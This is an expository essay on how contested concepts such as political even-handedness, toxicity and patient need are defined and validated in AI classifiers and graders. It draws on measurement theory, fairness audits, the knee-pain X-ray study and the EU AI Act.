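Anthropic repeated part of its test with GPT-5 as the grader, using the same written criteria. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. If someone asks for an essay in favor of keeping the death penalty and gets a paragraph about how complex the issue is, Claude would tend to fail the pair and GPT-5 might pass it. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

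The two graders gave different weight to parts of "even-handedness" that the instructions left open, so the definition depended partly on which grader was used. Neither grader's scoring clearly conflicted with the instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. As with the hate speech labels in the election study, these percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because one answer is much more common than the other. If each grader passed 90% of pairs, about the average score in the main results, correcting for chance would turn 92% agreement into about 0.56 and 85% into about 0.17. The real figures depend on how many pairs passed in those checks. Agreement also measures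 only consistency, and two graders that share a political leaning would agree very often.

Some evidence suggests that language models have such leanings when they classify political text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that made the same errors would make a neutral chatbot look left-leaning and would miss most far-right replies. This could affect studies like one from the Manhattan Institute, which used a language model to label chatbots' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A grader that compares two essays might make smaller errors, since it doesn't have to decide where the center is.

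Hall objects to companies grading themselves because a model may fail to detect a bias it shares, and because the public is unlikely to trust the results. In his team's research, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of Americans. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's test than to Anthropic's, because GPT-5 thinking graded its own replies and rated them better than those of older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least gave two competitors slightly higher scores than itself, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test with a different grader.

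A simpler definition makes the grader easier to check. The Post used a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to sort repeated answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both, and its labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time. This agreement is strong evidence that the model applied the reporter's definition, but a different reporter might have drawn the line between left and right elsewhere.

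### The center in other places and times

OpenAI wrote its prompts in American English and took many of its topics from the platforms of the main US parties. It says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. That may be true of refusing to answer or stating an opinion, but balanced coverage depends on which positions people in a country hold. The Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, but in Britain, Conservative governments have run a tax-funded health service for decades. A majority of Americans have long supported the death penalty, according to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, while Germany's constitution has prohibited it since 1949. A summary that gives each side equal space therefore looks moderate to readers in Texas but odd to readers in Berlin.

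Researchers can compare chatbots with German parties by using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that shows voters which parties they agree with. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had language models fill it in and found that larger models leaned further left. The language of the questions also changed the answers, so a test in English may not reflect what a German user sees. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models including ChatGPT, Gemini and France's Mistral. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that voters should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

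A test that compares two opposing sides can also miss biases that matter in multiparty systems, because differences between parties on the same side may average out. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an earlier study of how well language models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left and far right, and they also translated the Greens' speeches poorly.

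Even within one country, the result depends on whom the models are compared with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on a political scale alongside American legislators and judges, and then alongside voters from a national survey of 60,000 people. In the comparison with voters, the models looked much less moderate, and every one fell on the Democratic side. One plausible reason is that politicians are more polarized than the public, so a position that looks centrist in Congress can be left of the typical voter.

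The political center also moves over time. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. If voters move right and a chatbot stays where it was, readers in a survey will rate it as more left-leaning than before. The expectation of neutrality is itself fairly recent. Hall cites research showing that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised their ties to a party. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and critics say many avoided such issues instead.

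### Which questions are open

People who think neutrality can be tested have good evidence that it is more than a matter of taste. Democrats as well as conservatives saw a slant in chatbots, so conservatives' politics alone can't explain the perception. Readers of all parties preferred replies that they found unslanted, and a simple instruction produced more of them. Mirrored requests also reveal unequal treatment without anyone having to decide which side is right. If a chatbot writes a good essay for abolishing the death penalty and a weak one for keeping it, most people on either side could see that it has served one user worse.

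Critics reply that someone still has to choose which questions deserve two answers. When asked in 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more, Gemini left the answer to the individual, which Google quickly fixed. In the Post's test two years later, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, which counted as presenting both sides. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one value people care about and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Many scholars argue that a middle position tends to favor whichever side is already stronger.

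Testers who use mirrored requests still have to decide which questions are settled. For example, a pair could ask for one essay arguing that childhood vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. A chatbot would have to invent evidence to support both equally well. A sensible tester would leave this pair out, and so would be treating the question as settled. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", and OpenAI requires balance among "legitimate" ones. Both qualifications are reasonable, but each lets the company decide which viewpoints to exclude.

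The tests are therefore most convincing for disputes like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still want different things. They are weaker for disputes like immigration or climate policy, where people often disagree about the facts. Hall suggests that developers should state publicly when a model defaults to neutrality and when it states a conclusion. Outside organizations would then check whether the model behaves as described, but would not decide which conclusions are correct.

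## What measurement theory asks of a definition

OpenAI and Anthropic can check how consistently a grader applies their criteria, but a consistent grader could still be measuring something other than political bias. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for about a century, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They call such a concept a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it.

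### From predictions to consequences

Early testers usually compared test scores with a later result, such as whether a trainee pilot learned to fly, or had experts confirm that the questions covered the subject. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained what to do when neither check is good enough. No record shows how anxious a person really is, for example, and no set of questions covers anxiety completely. But a theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people sleep worse, and that their test scores rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relationships a *nomological network*. The more of these relationships researchers confirm, the stronger the case for the test. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

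Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity more broadly, as a judgment about both the interpretation of scores and the actions people take because of them. A test's social consequences therefore count as evidence about its construct validity.

Suppose a mathematics test consists of long word problems, and a school puts low scorers in a remedial class. Some low scorers know the mathematics but read poorly, and their misplacement reveals a fault in the test. Others score low because nobody taught them the mathematics. Messick would treat any harm to this second group as a problem of social policy, since the test measured their knowledge correctly.

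This distinction is close to the one between a proxy error and a dispute over values, but it works only if people agree on what the test should measure, and Messick admits that they may not. For example, marks for explaining an answer well might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but they are relevant in a test of "mathematical power", which the American mathematics teachers' council defines to include communication.

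### Causes and claims

In 2004 the Dutch psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected that the concept of validity had become far too broad. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes its liquid expand. Bathroom scales don't measure height, although their readings correlate with it. The consequences of using a test matter to whether anyone should use it, but not to what it measures.

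Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, has answered that many interpretations of scores don't involve a hidden cause. A typing test samples the work a typist will do, and an employer can rely on it without a theory of typing ability. Kane treats validity as a property of the claims people make based on scores, and he thinks more ambitious claims need more evidence. He says testers should lay out the argument for these claims, from the answers to the score and from the score to the decision, then look for evidence on the weakest steps.

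The three accounts give different results for a disputed concept. In the invented example, group A accepts a joke about a religious custom and group B finds it toxic. On Messick's account, anyone judging a toxicity score has to consider what happens when a platform leaves the joke up, and whether that is consistent with "other social values." Since the two groups have different values, they could disagree about whether the score is valid even given the same evidence.

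Borsboom's account avoids this, but it may imply that toxicity can't be measured. If the two groups react to different things, comments may have no single property that causes the scores. A comment's tendency to offend members of group B could still be such a property, so a classifier might validly measure that.

On Kane's account, a developer can claim only that the score predicts how the hired raters would vote, which is fairly easy to support. A platform that uses the score to hide comments also claims that these are the right comments to hide, and it has to defend that claim separately. UnitedHealth defended its score as a prediction of cost, but the hospital in the study was using it to judge need.

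For a disputed concept, the narrower name ("offensive to group B") seems the most honest option, and Kane could accept it too. A platform that uses it still has to decide whose offense should count.

### Evidence about a toxicity score

Jacobs and Wallach combine these traditions into a checklist of seven kinds of validity, plus reliability. They do not apply it to toxicity, but scores like Perspective's are a good test case.

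*Reliability* means that similar inputs get similar scores, including at different times. Perspective failed this check whenever Jigsaw retrained it and an unchanged comment got a new score. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. For toxicity, reliability has to include this agreement because the labels come from raters, and the community members who judged reclaimed slurs agreed only weakly with one another.

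*Face validity* means that the scores look plausible. A high toxicity score for "I am a gay man" fails this check, which Jacobs and Wallach call a "sniff test". They admit that it is subjective, so members of groups A and B could disagree about whether a low score for the joke looks plausible.

*Content validity* means the operational definition covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. A toxicity score based only on swear words would miss a polite threat.

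*Convergent validity* means that the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same concept. Agreement between Perspective and Detoxify would be weak evidence of it, because Detoxify learned from data released by Jigsaw, which built Perspective. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that risk scores may agree only because they all use arrests.

*Discriminant validity* means that the scores don't vary with things the classifier isn't meant to measure. If they rise whenever a comment is in African American English, the classifier is partly measuring dialect.

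*Predictive validity* means that the scores predict related things that weren't used to build the classifier. By Jigsaw's definition, toxic comments are likely to make someone leave a discussion, so people should leave more often after a high-scoring comment, which the usual accuracy figure doesn't measure.

*Hypothesis validity* means that the scores support what researchers have good reason to believe about the concept. If interviews and police reports show that female politicians receive more abuse than male ones, toxicity scores for replies to these politicians should show the same difference. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is blurry.

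*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. If developers filter training text with Perspective and the resulting language model writes African American English badly, that counts against using the scores as a filter, however well they match the labels.

A dispute about the concept can affect several of these checks, content validity most of all. To find out whether a definition leaves anything out, an auditor needs a list of what belongs in it, and the two groups have different lists. Messick says a measure can fail by being too narrow and missing part of the concept, or by being too broad and picking up something irrelevant. No score for the joke will satisfy both groups, because members of group B will call the classifier too narrow if it ignores the joke, and members of group A will call it too broad if it flags the joke.

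More data can't settle this, though it might settle whether high scores predict departures. Even then, a classifier trained on group A's labels and one trained on group B's could both pass the test, because each may predict when members of the group that supplied its labels leave.

Some traditions in measurement require agreement on one version of a concept before anyone can establish content validity. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical, since people want to measure many contested concepts anyway. They ask only that developers state which version they are measuring. An auditor can then at least check the classifier against that version.

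### Equal scores at equal levels

Measurement theory also has an exact definition of treating groups alike. Let C be a person's level of the target concept, X the score and G the person's group. A measure has *measurement invariance* if, for every score x, level c and group g,

P(X = x | C = c, G = g) = P(X = x | C = c).

Measurement theory requires that people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. Women can still score higher than men on average on a depression questionnaire, as long as a woman and a man who are equally depressed have the same chance of each score.

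Nobody can observe C, so researchers infer it from the answers to several questions. A common model of the answer to question j is

X_j = τ_j + λ_j C + error,

where τ_j is the expected answer from someone whose level is zero, and λ_j is how much the answer rises with each additional unit of C. Researchers first check whether the same questions go together in both groups. They then force each λ to be equal across groups, and after that each τ. If the model fits the data much worse after one of these steps, at least one question probably works differently in the two groups. Equal λs and τs give equally depressed people the same expected score. For the whole distribution to match, as the definition requires, the errors must also behave alike.

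Suppose one question is about how often the person cries, with λ = 1 in both groups but τ = 1 for men and τ = 2 for women. A man and a woman who both have depression at level 3 will on average answer 4 and 5, respectively. The woman's total is one point too high, and the researcher should drop the question or correct for the difference.

This works only if the other questions are sound. Suppose women's answers are too high on every question, by λ_j d. Since

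(τ_j + λ_j d) + λ_j C = τ_j + λ_j (C + d),

the data look exactly as they would if women really were more depressed by the amount d. The researcher has to assume that at least one question is unbiased, or bring in evidence from outside the questionnaire.

The definition also assumes that C means the same thing in both groups. The first step can support this assumption only indirectly, by showing that the same questions group together in both. For toxicity, the assumption often fails. Suppose a platform has 100 comments by members of a community that has reclaimed a slur and 100 by other people. Everyone agrees that 20 of the other people's comments are toxic, and the classifier flags exactly those. It also flags the 20 community members' comments that outside raters find toxic, but raters from the community find only five of those 20 toxic.

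The classifier is invariant under the outsiders' labels, because it flags every comment they label toxic and none they label harmless, whoever wrote it. Under the community's labels, it flags 15 of the 95 harmless comments by community members, or 16%, and none of the 80 harmless comments by other people. An auditor has to decide whose idea of toxicity C stands for before they can say whether the classifier treats both groups of authors alike.

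The researchers in the hospital study checked calibration, which compares people with the same score. Invariance compares people with the same level of what is being measured. A measure can have one without the other. For example, a medical test might detect 90% of ill people and clear 90% of healthy ones in each of two groups. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second are ill, 90% of positive results are correct in the first group but only 50% in the second, so the test is invariant but not calibrated across the groups.

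The best-known argument about fair classifiers depended on this difference. In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, wrongly gave high risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, an imperfect tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that putting the argument in mathematical terms hid it from the people most affected.

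### X-ray grades and knee pain

Toxicity is hard to test for invariance because people disagree about what counts as toxic. People disagree much less about what a knee arthritis scale should measure, but a scale in everyday use may still work worse for one group. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when doctors give their X-rays the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse, or the grades miss something inside the knee.

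The usual grades run from 0 to 4 and come from a 1957 paper by Jonas Kellgren and John Lawrence. They depend mainly on bony spurs and on how much the space between the bones has narrowed. In Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?*, Ziad Obermeyer, the lead author of the hospital study, traces doctors' knowledge of the disease to 1950s research on Lancashire coal miners. This is slightly simplified. Kellgren had studied rheumatism in miners at Bedford Colliery, but he and Lawrence tested their grades on X-rays of 85 people aged 55 to 64 from an urban population. Neither group is likely to have included many Black people.

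Later researchers also used five different descriptions of the scale's grades. When two trained readers applied all five to the knees of 3,071 people, the results agreed only moderately with those from the original description. The differences can affect treatment, because some American insurers ask for the grade before they pay for a knee replacement.

Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how Obermeyer and several colleagues, including the computer scientist Jure Leskovec, trained a neural network to read knee X-rays. The network mainly learned to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, rather than relying only on radiologists' grades. Patients reported pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (no pain). The network trained on 25,049 X-ray observations, without information about race or income, and the researchers then tested it on 1,295 other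 patients. The table shows the average gap in pain scores between groups, in points, and how much it shrinks among knees with the same grade or the same network score.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain | At the same X-ray grade | At the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
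| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The standard grades explain 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores explain 43%. Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee." The figures don't fully support that claim, because the scores leave more than half of the gap unexplained. The rest could come from outside the knee, or from damage that an X-ray doesn't show. The network also predicts any one person's pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grades.

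The difference could still affect who is offered surgery. The researchers imagined a rule that offers knee replacement to patients with both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage by the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%, with the same total number of knees counted as severely damaged. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the project as its main case because the researchers built the algorithm to reduce a disparity, while most earlier work had only looked for disparities.

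The network may have relied on who the patient was instead of what was wrong with the knee. According to Dartmouth Health, researchers used X-rays from the same national collection to train models that "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Another network correctly identified the clinic an X-ray came from more than 95% of the time. If clinics treat different kinds of patients, a network can learn a good deal about pain without using the cartilage in the image.

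Obermeyer and Leskovec's team found no sign that their network relied on the clinic, and its scores also predicted pain within racial groups. This shows that it learned more than race, though race may still have played a part. As a stronger check, the team retrained the network without any Black patients. That version could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grades on average. Some of that increase may come from kinds of damage that are rarer in white patients and some from recognizing race, but the experiment can't separate the two.

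The team could not tell which features of the knee the network uses, and did not test whether patients do better when doctors see its scores. The new label also depends on invariance, meaning that the pain questionnaire has to work the same way for everyone. If people in one group give lower ratings for the same pain, a network trained on those ratings will learn to score their knees as less damaged. Still, using the grades to find the cause of a patient's pain looks like a proxy error. A researcher who wants to track cartilage loss, whether or not it hurts, might reasonably keep using the grades.

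### How practitioners choose a target

Few developers go through a list like Jacobs and Wallach's. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from healthcare, about how they had chosen what their models should predict. They mostly started with the data they had and looked for something in it that a model could usefully predict, whereas measurement textbooks assume that researchers define a concept and then collect data to fit it.

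The participants weighed validity against how accurately a model could predict the target, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work in other places. They were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One participant would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. Another, who was predicting complications of diabetes, started with heart disease but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Some of the model's inputs were closely related to how the project defined kidney problems, which made good results easier to get. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been more careful with a tool for patients.

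Some of the data scientists interviewed did consider validity. One was developing a model to flag people at risk of celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and it predicted test results well. The team then realized that doctors had tested only people who already seemed ill, while the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. They found no way around this and gave up the project. Another participant in effect checked content validity by working with a vet to revise definitions of animal diseases 20 to 30 times, looking for animals that the current version put in the wrong category.

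A third participant measured students' work ethic as the difference between their school grades and the grades their test scores would predict. Students whose grades were lower than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic. These students were more willing to copy homework in a class the participant taught, and were less likely to graduate. Guerdan and colleagues count this as evidence of consequential validity, but in Jacobs and Wallach's terms it is closer to predictive validity. Consequential validity would depend on what happened to the students the model labeled lazy, some of whom may have had a job or a sick parent.

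A sample of fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks can't show how common any of this is, and people describing their own work may make it sound more orderly than it was. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) watched a target being chosen during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the company's businesses collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Managers wanted to improve the leads' "quality".

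Staff disagreed about what quality meant, but settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team had too little data to predict them. It used credit scores instead, which it had as rough ranges for about 10% of leads. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. But many people fell in a range from 476 to 525, and for them the model did little better than chance. Two months later, the company halted the project.

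The team changed the target because of missing data, but the change would have affected borrowers. With dealers' decisions as the target, almost every applicant would have gone to the dealer most likely to say yes, though the model would also have reproduced any prejudice in dealers' past decisions. With the credit score as the target, the company might never have referred people scoring below 500, including some whom a dealer would have accepted, but it might also have sent dealers the kind of applicants they had previously turned down. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. They report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice.

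Academic researchers have more freedom to collect data that fit a concept, but many of their tests have similar weaknesses. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review of 445 language model benchmarks, conducted with 29 experts. Most of the papers defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those concepts were contested. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. If one chatbot scores a point higher than another on a benchmark for harmlessness, the difference may be due to chance, or it may depend on an idea of harm that many users don't share.

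## How to find and audit the definition inside a classifier

Few developers write down the definition their classifier applies, so an auditor usually has to piece it together from records. The auditor can then find out whose results would change under another reasonable definition, and whether conclusions about the classifier depend on labels that may be wrong.

### Documents, instructions and label sources

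An auditor must first find out where the labels came from. If they came from a database, the auditor needs to know which field the developer used, what period it covers and whom it leaves out. If raters supplied them, the auditor needs to know exactly what question the raters answered, what examples they saw, how the developer recruited them, and what rules it used to combine their answers and set the threshold.

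These details can be more informative than a tool's name. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) describes the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services first. It adds up three predictions about the next 12 months: the chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. The tool therefore measures the need for housing by how likely someone is to use hospitals and jails. Someone who sleeps in a car and is unlikely to use either would get a low score, however much they needed a home.

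In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate two steps in building a predictive tool. In the measurement step, developers choose which records will stand in for the target concept. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that stand-in. The usual accuracy checks test only the prediction step. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed published methods for combining human and machine judgment and wrote out what each assumed about its labels. Five treated the label and the target concept as the same thing.

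They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that other researchers proposed for child welfare tools. The auditor imagines a model that predicts its label perfectly and lists whatever would still be wrong. A perfect version of the housing tool would still overlook the person in the car. The test costs nothing, but it reveals only the problems that the auditor can think of.

Written definitions can mislead an auditor, because raters may not have followed them. Jigsaw's raters, for example, could call a comment toxic on looser grounds than its published definition allowed. Definitions can also be unclear. When Agarwal and colleagues tried to recover structured definitions from published papers and coding manuals, they found some points ambiguous and had to organize the distinctions themselves. One recovered entry described explicit hate-based rhetoric as "unambiguous in its potential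 to be hateful", which wouldn't help anyone classify a particular post. An auditor who fills such gaps by guessing may audit a definition that no rater used. The auditor can check the reconstructed definition by applying it to a sample of the labeled examples. Frequent mismatches suggest that the raters weren't following it.

### Documents that European law requires

Outside auditors often can't get these records. The European Union's AI Act will require developers to create many of them, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, software that sorts job applications and credit scoring as examples. Under Annex IV of the Act as published in 2024, a developer's technical documentation must cover the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimize for, and how the developer labeled the training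 data. If such a rule had covered the hospital software, its maker would have had to document that the software predicted total cost.

These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the three examples above, apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published only one of these standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems and did not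 fix them.

Even after those dates, the documentation is meant for national authorities and, for some systems, the organizations that certify them. Journalists, researchers and the people scored by a system have no general right under the Act to read it. Ordinary comment filters are not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties do not cover them.

### People whose result depends on the target

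When several targets seem reasonable, an auditor can measure how much the choice between them matters. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this *multi-target multiplicity*. Their method is for programs with limited places, and it needs data that record every plausible target for the same people. The auditor trains a model for each target, puts the predictions on a common scale, and combines them into one score:

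score(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + ... + α_K ŷ_K(x).

Here ŷ₁(x) is the prediction of the first target for person x, α₁ is the weight on that target, and K is the number of targets. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. Giving one target a weight of 1 is the same as using that target alone. A person's selection depends on the target if some weights put them among the top scorers and other weights don't.

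Suppose a hospital has one place in its nursing program and three candidates. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ada scores 90 for predicted cost and 40 for predicted illness. Ben scores 50 and 90, and Cleo scores 75 and 70.

| Weight on cost | Weight on illness | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40 | 90 | 70 | Ben |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 70 | 72.5 | Cleo |
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 58 | 74 | Ada |
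| 100% | 0% | 90 | 50 | 75 | Ada |

Cleo gets the place when the weight on cost is between 44% and 67%. An auditor who only swapped one label for another, as in the original hospital study, would never have seen her come first. If the hospital had two places, Cleo would get one whatever the weights, and only whether Ada or Ben got the other would depend on the weights.

With real data, a computer searches for each person's highest and lowest possible rank over all weightings. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the public version of the hospital data, which is partly synthetic, with total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as the targets. Selection depended on the weights in nearly 5% of cases. For comparison, they took one target at a time and considered every linear model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Switching among those models changed selection in about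 1% to 2% of cases. The choice of target therefore seems to matter more than the choice among good models of one target. The size of the difference is less certain because, under the formulas the paper cites, the 5% is a share of all patients and the 1% to 2% is a share of those selected.

The researchers also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. Those weights were 5% for total cost, 0% for avoidable cost and 95% for chronic conditions, which is close to using chronic conditions alone.

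When the program took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected qualified under every weighting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues see this as a strong justification for selecting those patients. It is a good reply to the objection that the choice was arbitrary, but it doesn't show the choice was right. Patients who never see a doctor, for example, would probably be left out under every weighting.

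### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with a single target, two models can be equally accurate and still treat people differently. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that such models may be measuring different things. In one example, two linear models estimated temperature from air-quality readings. Both used humidity, but they used partly different chemical sensors. On data from a later period, their average errors were similar. Their margins of error were about equally reliable, and their accuracy fell at a similar rate as the inputs became noisier. But the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

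Žliobaitė concludes that the outputs can't count as measurements of temperature. A skeptic could reply that both models measure temperature, each with its own systematic error, which a thermometer would reveal. No such instrument exists for toxicity, so disagreement between equally accurate models may be the only warning an auditor gets. Suppose two comment filters each match 90% of the labels, but one makes most of its mistakes on sarcasm and the other on African American English. An auditor who looks only at accuracy will treat them as interchangeable, although they wrongly hide different people's comments.

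This check needs at least two models, and a company may supply only one. It also can't show which model is right, and two models may agree only because they learned the same fault from the same labels.

### Conclusions that survive wrong labels

When no better target is on record, an auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It helps to know how labels go wrong, and Guerdan and colleagues describe five sources of what they call *target variable bias*.

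*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the label and the target concept, such as when the label measures cost but the target is illness. *Intervention effects* occur when an earlier decision changed the outcome. *Selective labels* are outcomes that appear in the data only for people who received a certain decision, such as rearrest for defendants whom a judge released. *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the data contain too few outcomes for some groups. *Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data, such as what a caller told a social worker, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

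The effects of past interventions on training data are easy to overlook. Suppose a school tutors its weakest pupils, which cuts their risk of failing from 60% to 20%. Average pupils get no tutoring, and 30% of them fail. A model trained on the school's records will rate the weakest pupils as less likely to fail than the average ones. If the school then uses the model to assign tutors, it will take tutors away from the pupils who need them most.

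Only measurement error affects labels that raters assign, because a decision to hide a comment doesn't change how toxic it was.

The auditor assumes an upper limit on the share of wrong labels and works out the best and worst cases. Suppose a court's risk tool covers 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group have no recorded rearrest. Of those, the tool rated 30 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women as high-risk, so its false positive rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. But some people without a rearrest may have committed a crime and not been caught.

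| Largest share of wrong labels among men and among women | Possible gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points |
| 2% | 6 to 15 points |
| 5% | 0 to 22 points |

If 5% of the labels are wrong, up to ten men and ten women are mislabeled. If those ten men were all rated high-risk and those ten women were all rated low-risk, both rates become 20 out of 90 and the gap disappears. If instead the men were all rated low-risk and the women high-risk, the rates become 30 out of 90 for men and 10 out of 90 for women. The finding that the tool is harder on men holds if 2% of the labels are wrong, but may not hold if 5% are.

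Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of calculation in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a diagram of causes and effects that includes how the recorded label departs from the true outcome, sets the largest error to allow, and adds any other assumptions. A computer then searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure compatible with the data and the diagram. The only data the method needs are each person's group, label and prediction. On data from the COMPAS risk tool, it gave the same limits that other researchers worked out by hand in 2020.

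Fawkes and colleagues found proxy labels in 69% of the standard fairness datasets they examined. They then tested how well common fairness measures held up across 14 datasets. Demographic parity, which requires a tool to select the same share of each group, held up best. Comparisons of false positive rates were more fragile. The most fragile measures compared how often predictions came true in each group, which is close to the calibration test in the hospital study. But the robustness of demographic parity is not a reason to prefer it. Wrong labels don't affect it because it doesn't use labels, so it also can't show whether the sickest patients got the places.

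Several faults in the data can together make a fairness result almost meaningless. In a standard dataset on adults' incomes, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people raised the worst case to the highest value the fairness measure can take. The true value may be much lower, but this can't be determined from the data alone.

Auditors can get a narrower range by assuming more. On the COMPAS data, the researchers assumed that label errors were unrelated to a person's characteristics other than their group. Two of the three ranges became much narrower, and the third shrank to a single value. The assumption is hard to believe, since people who live where police patrol more are more likely to be caught. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and they advise auditors to start with few assumptions before adding others.

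### Definitions from the people affected

An auditor may also want to compare a classifier with a definition from the people it affects. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried to produce such definitions in workshops with 27 people. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in Britain, nine came from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it, such as a guide cane or a Kerala racing boat, and said which pictures were fit to show the public and why.

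The researchers turned these comments into a rubric for each object, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a picture has to meet. For example, a guide cane has to be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and it can't look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. A language model made mistakes when it wrote its own rubrics. It required a display for visual feedback on a braille notetaker, which is a device for reading and writing notes by touch. The workshops also produced preferences that no manual could supply. For example, notetakers commonly have either a standard keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille one.

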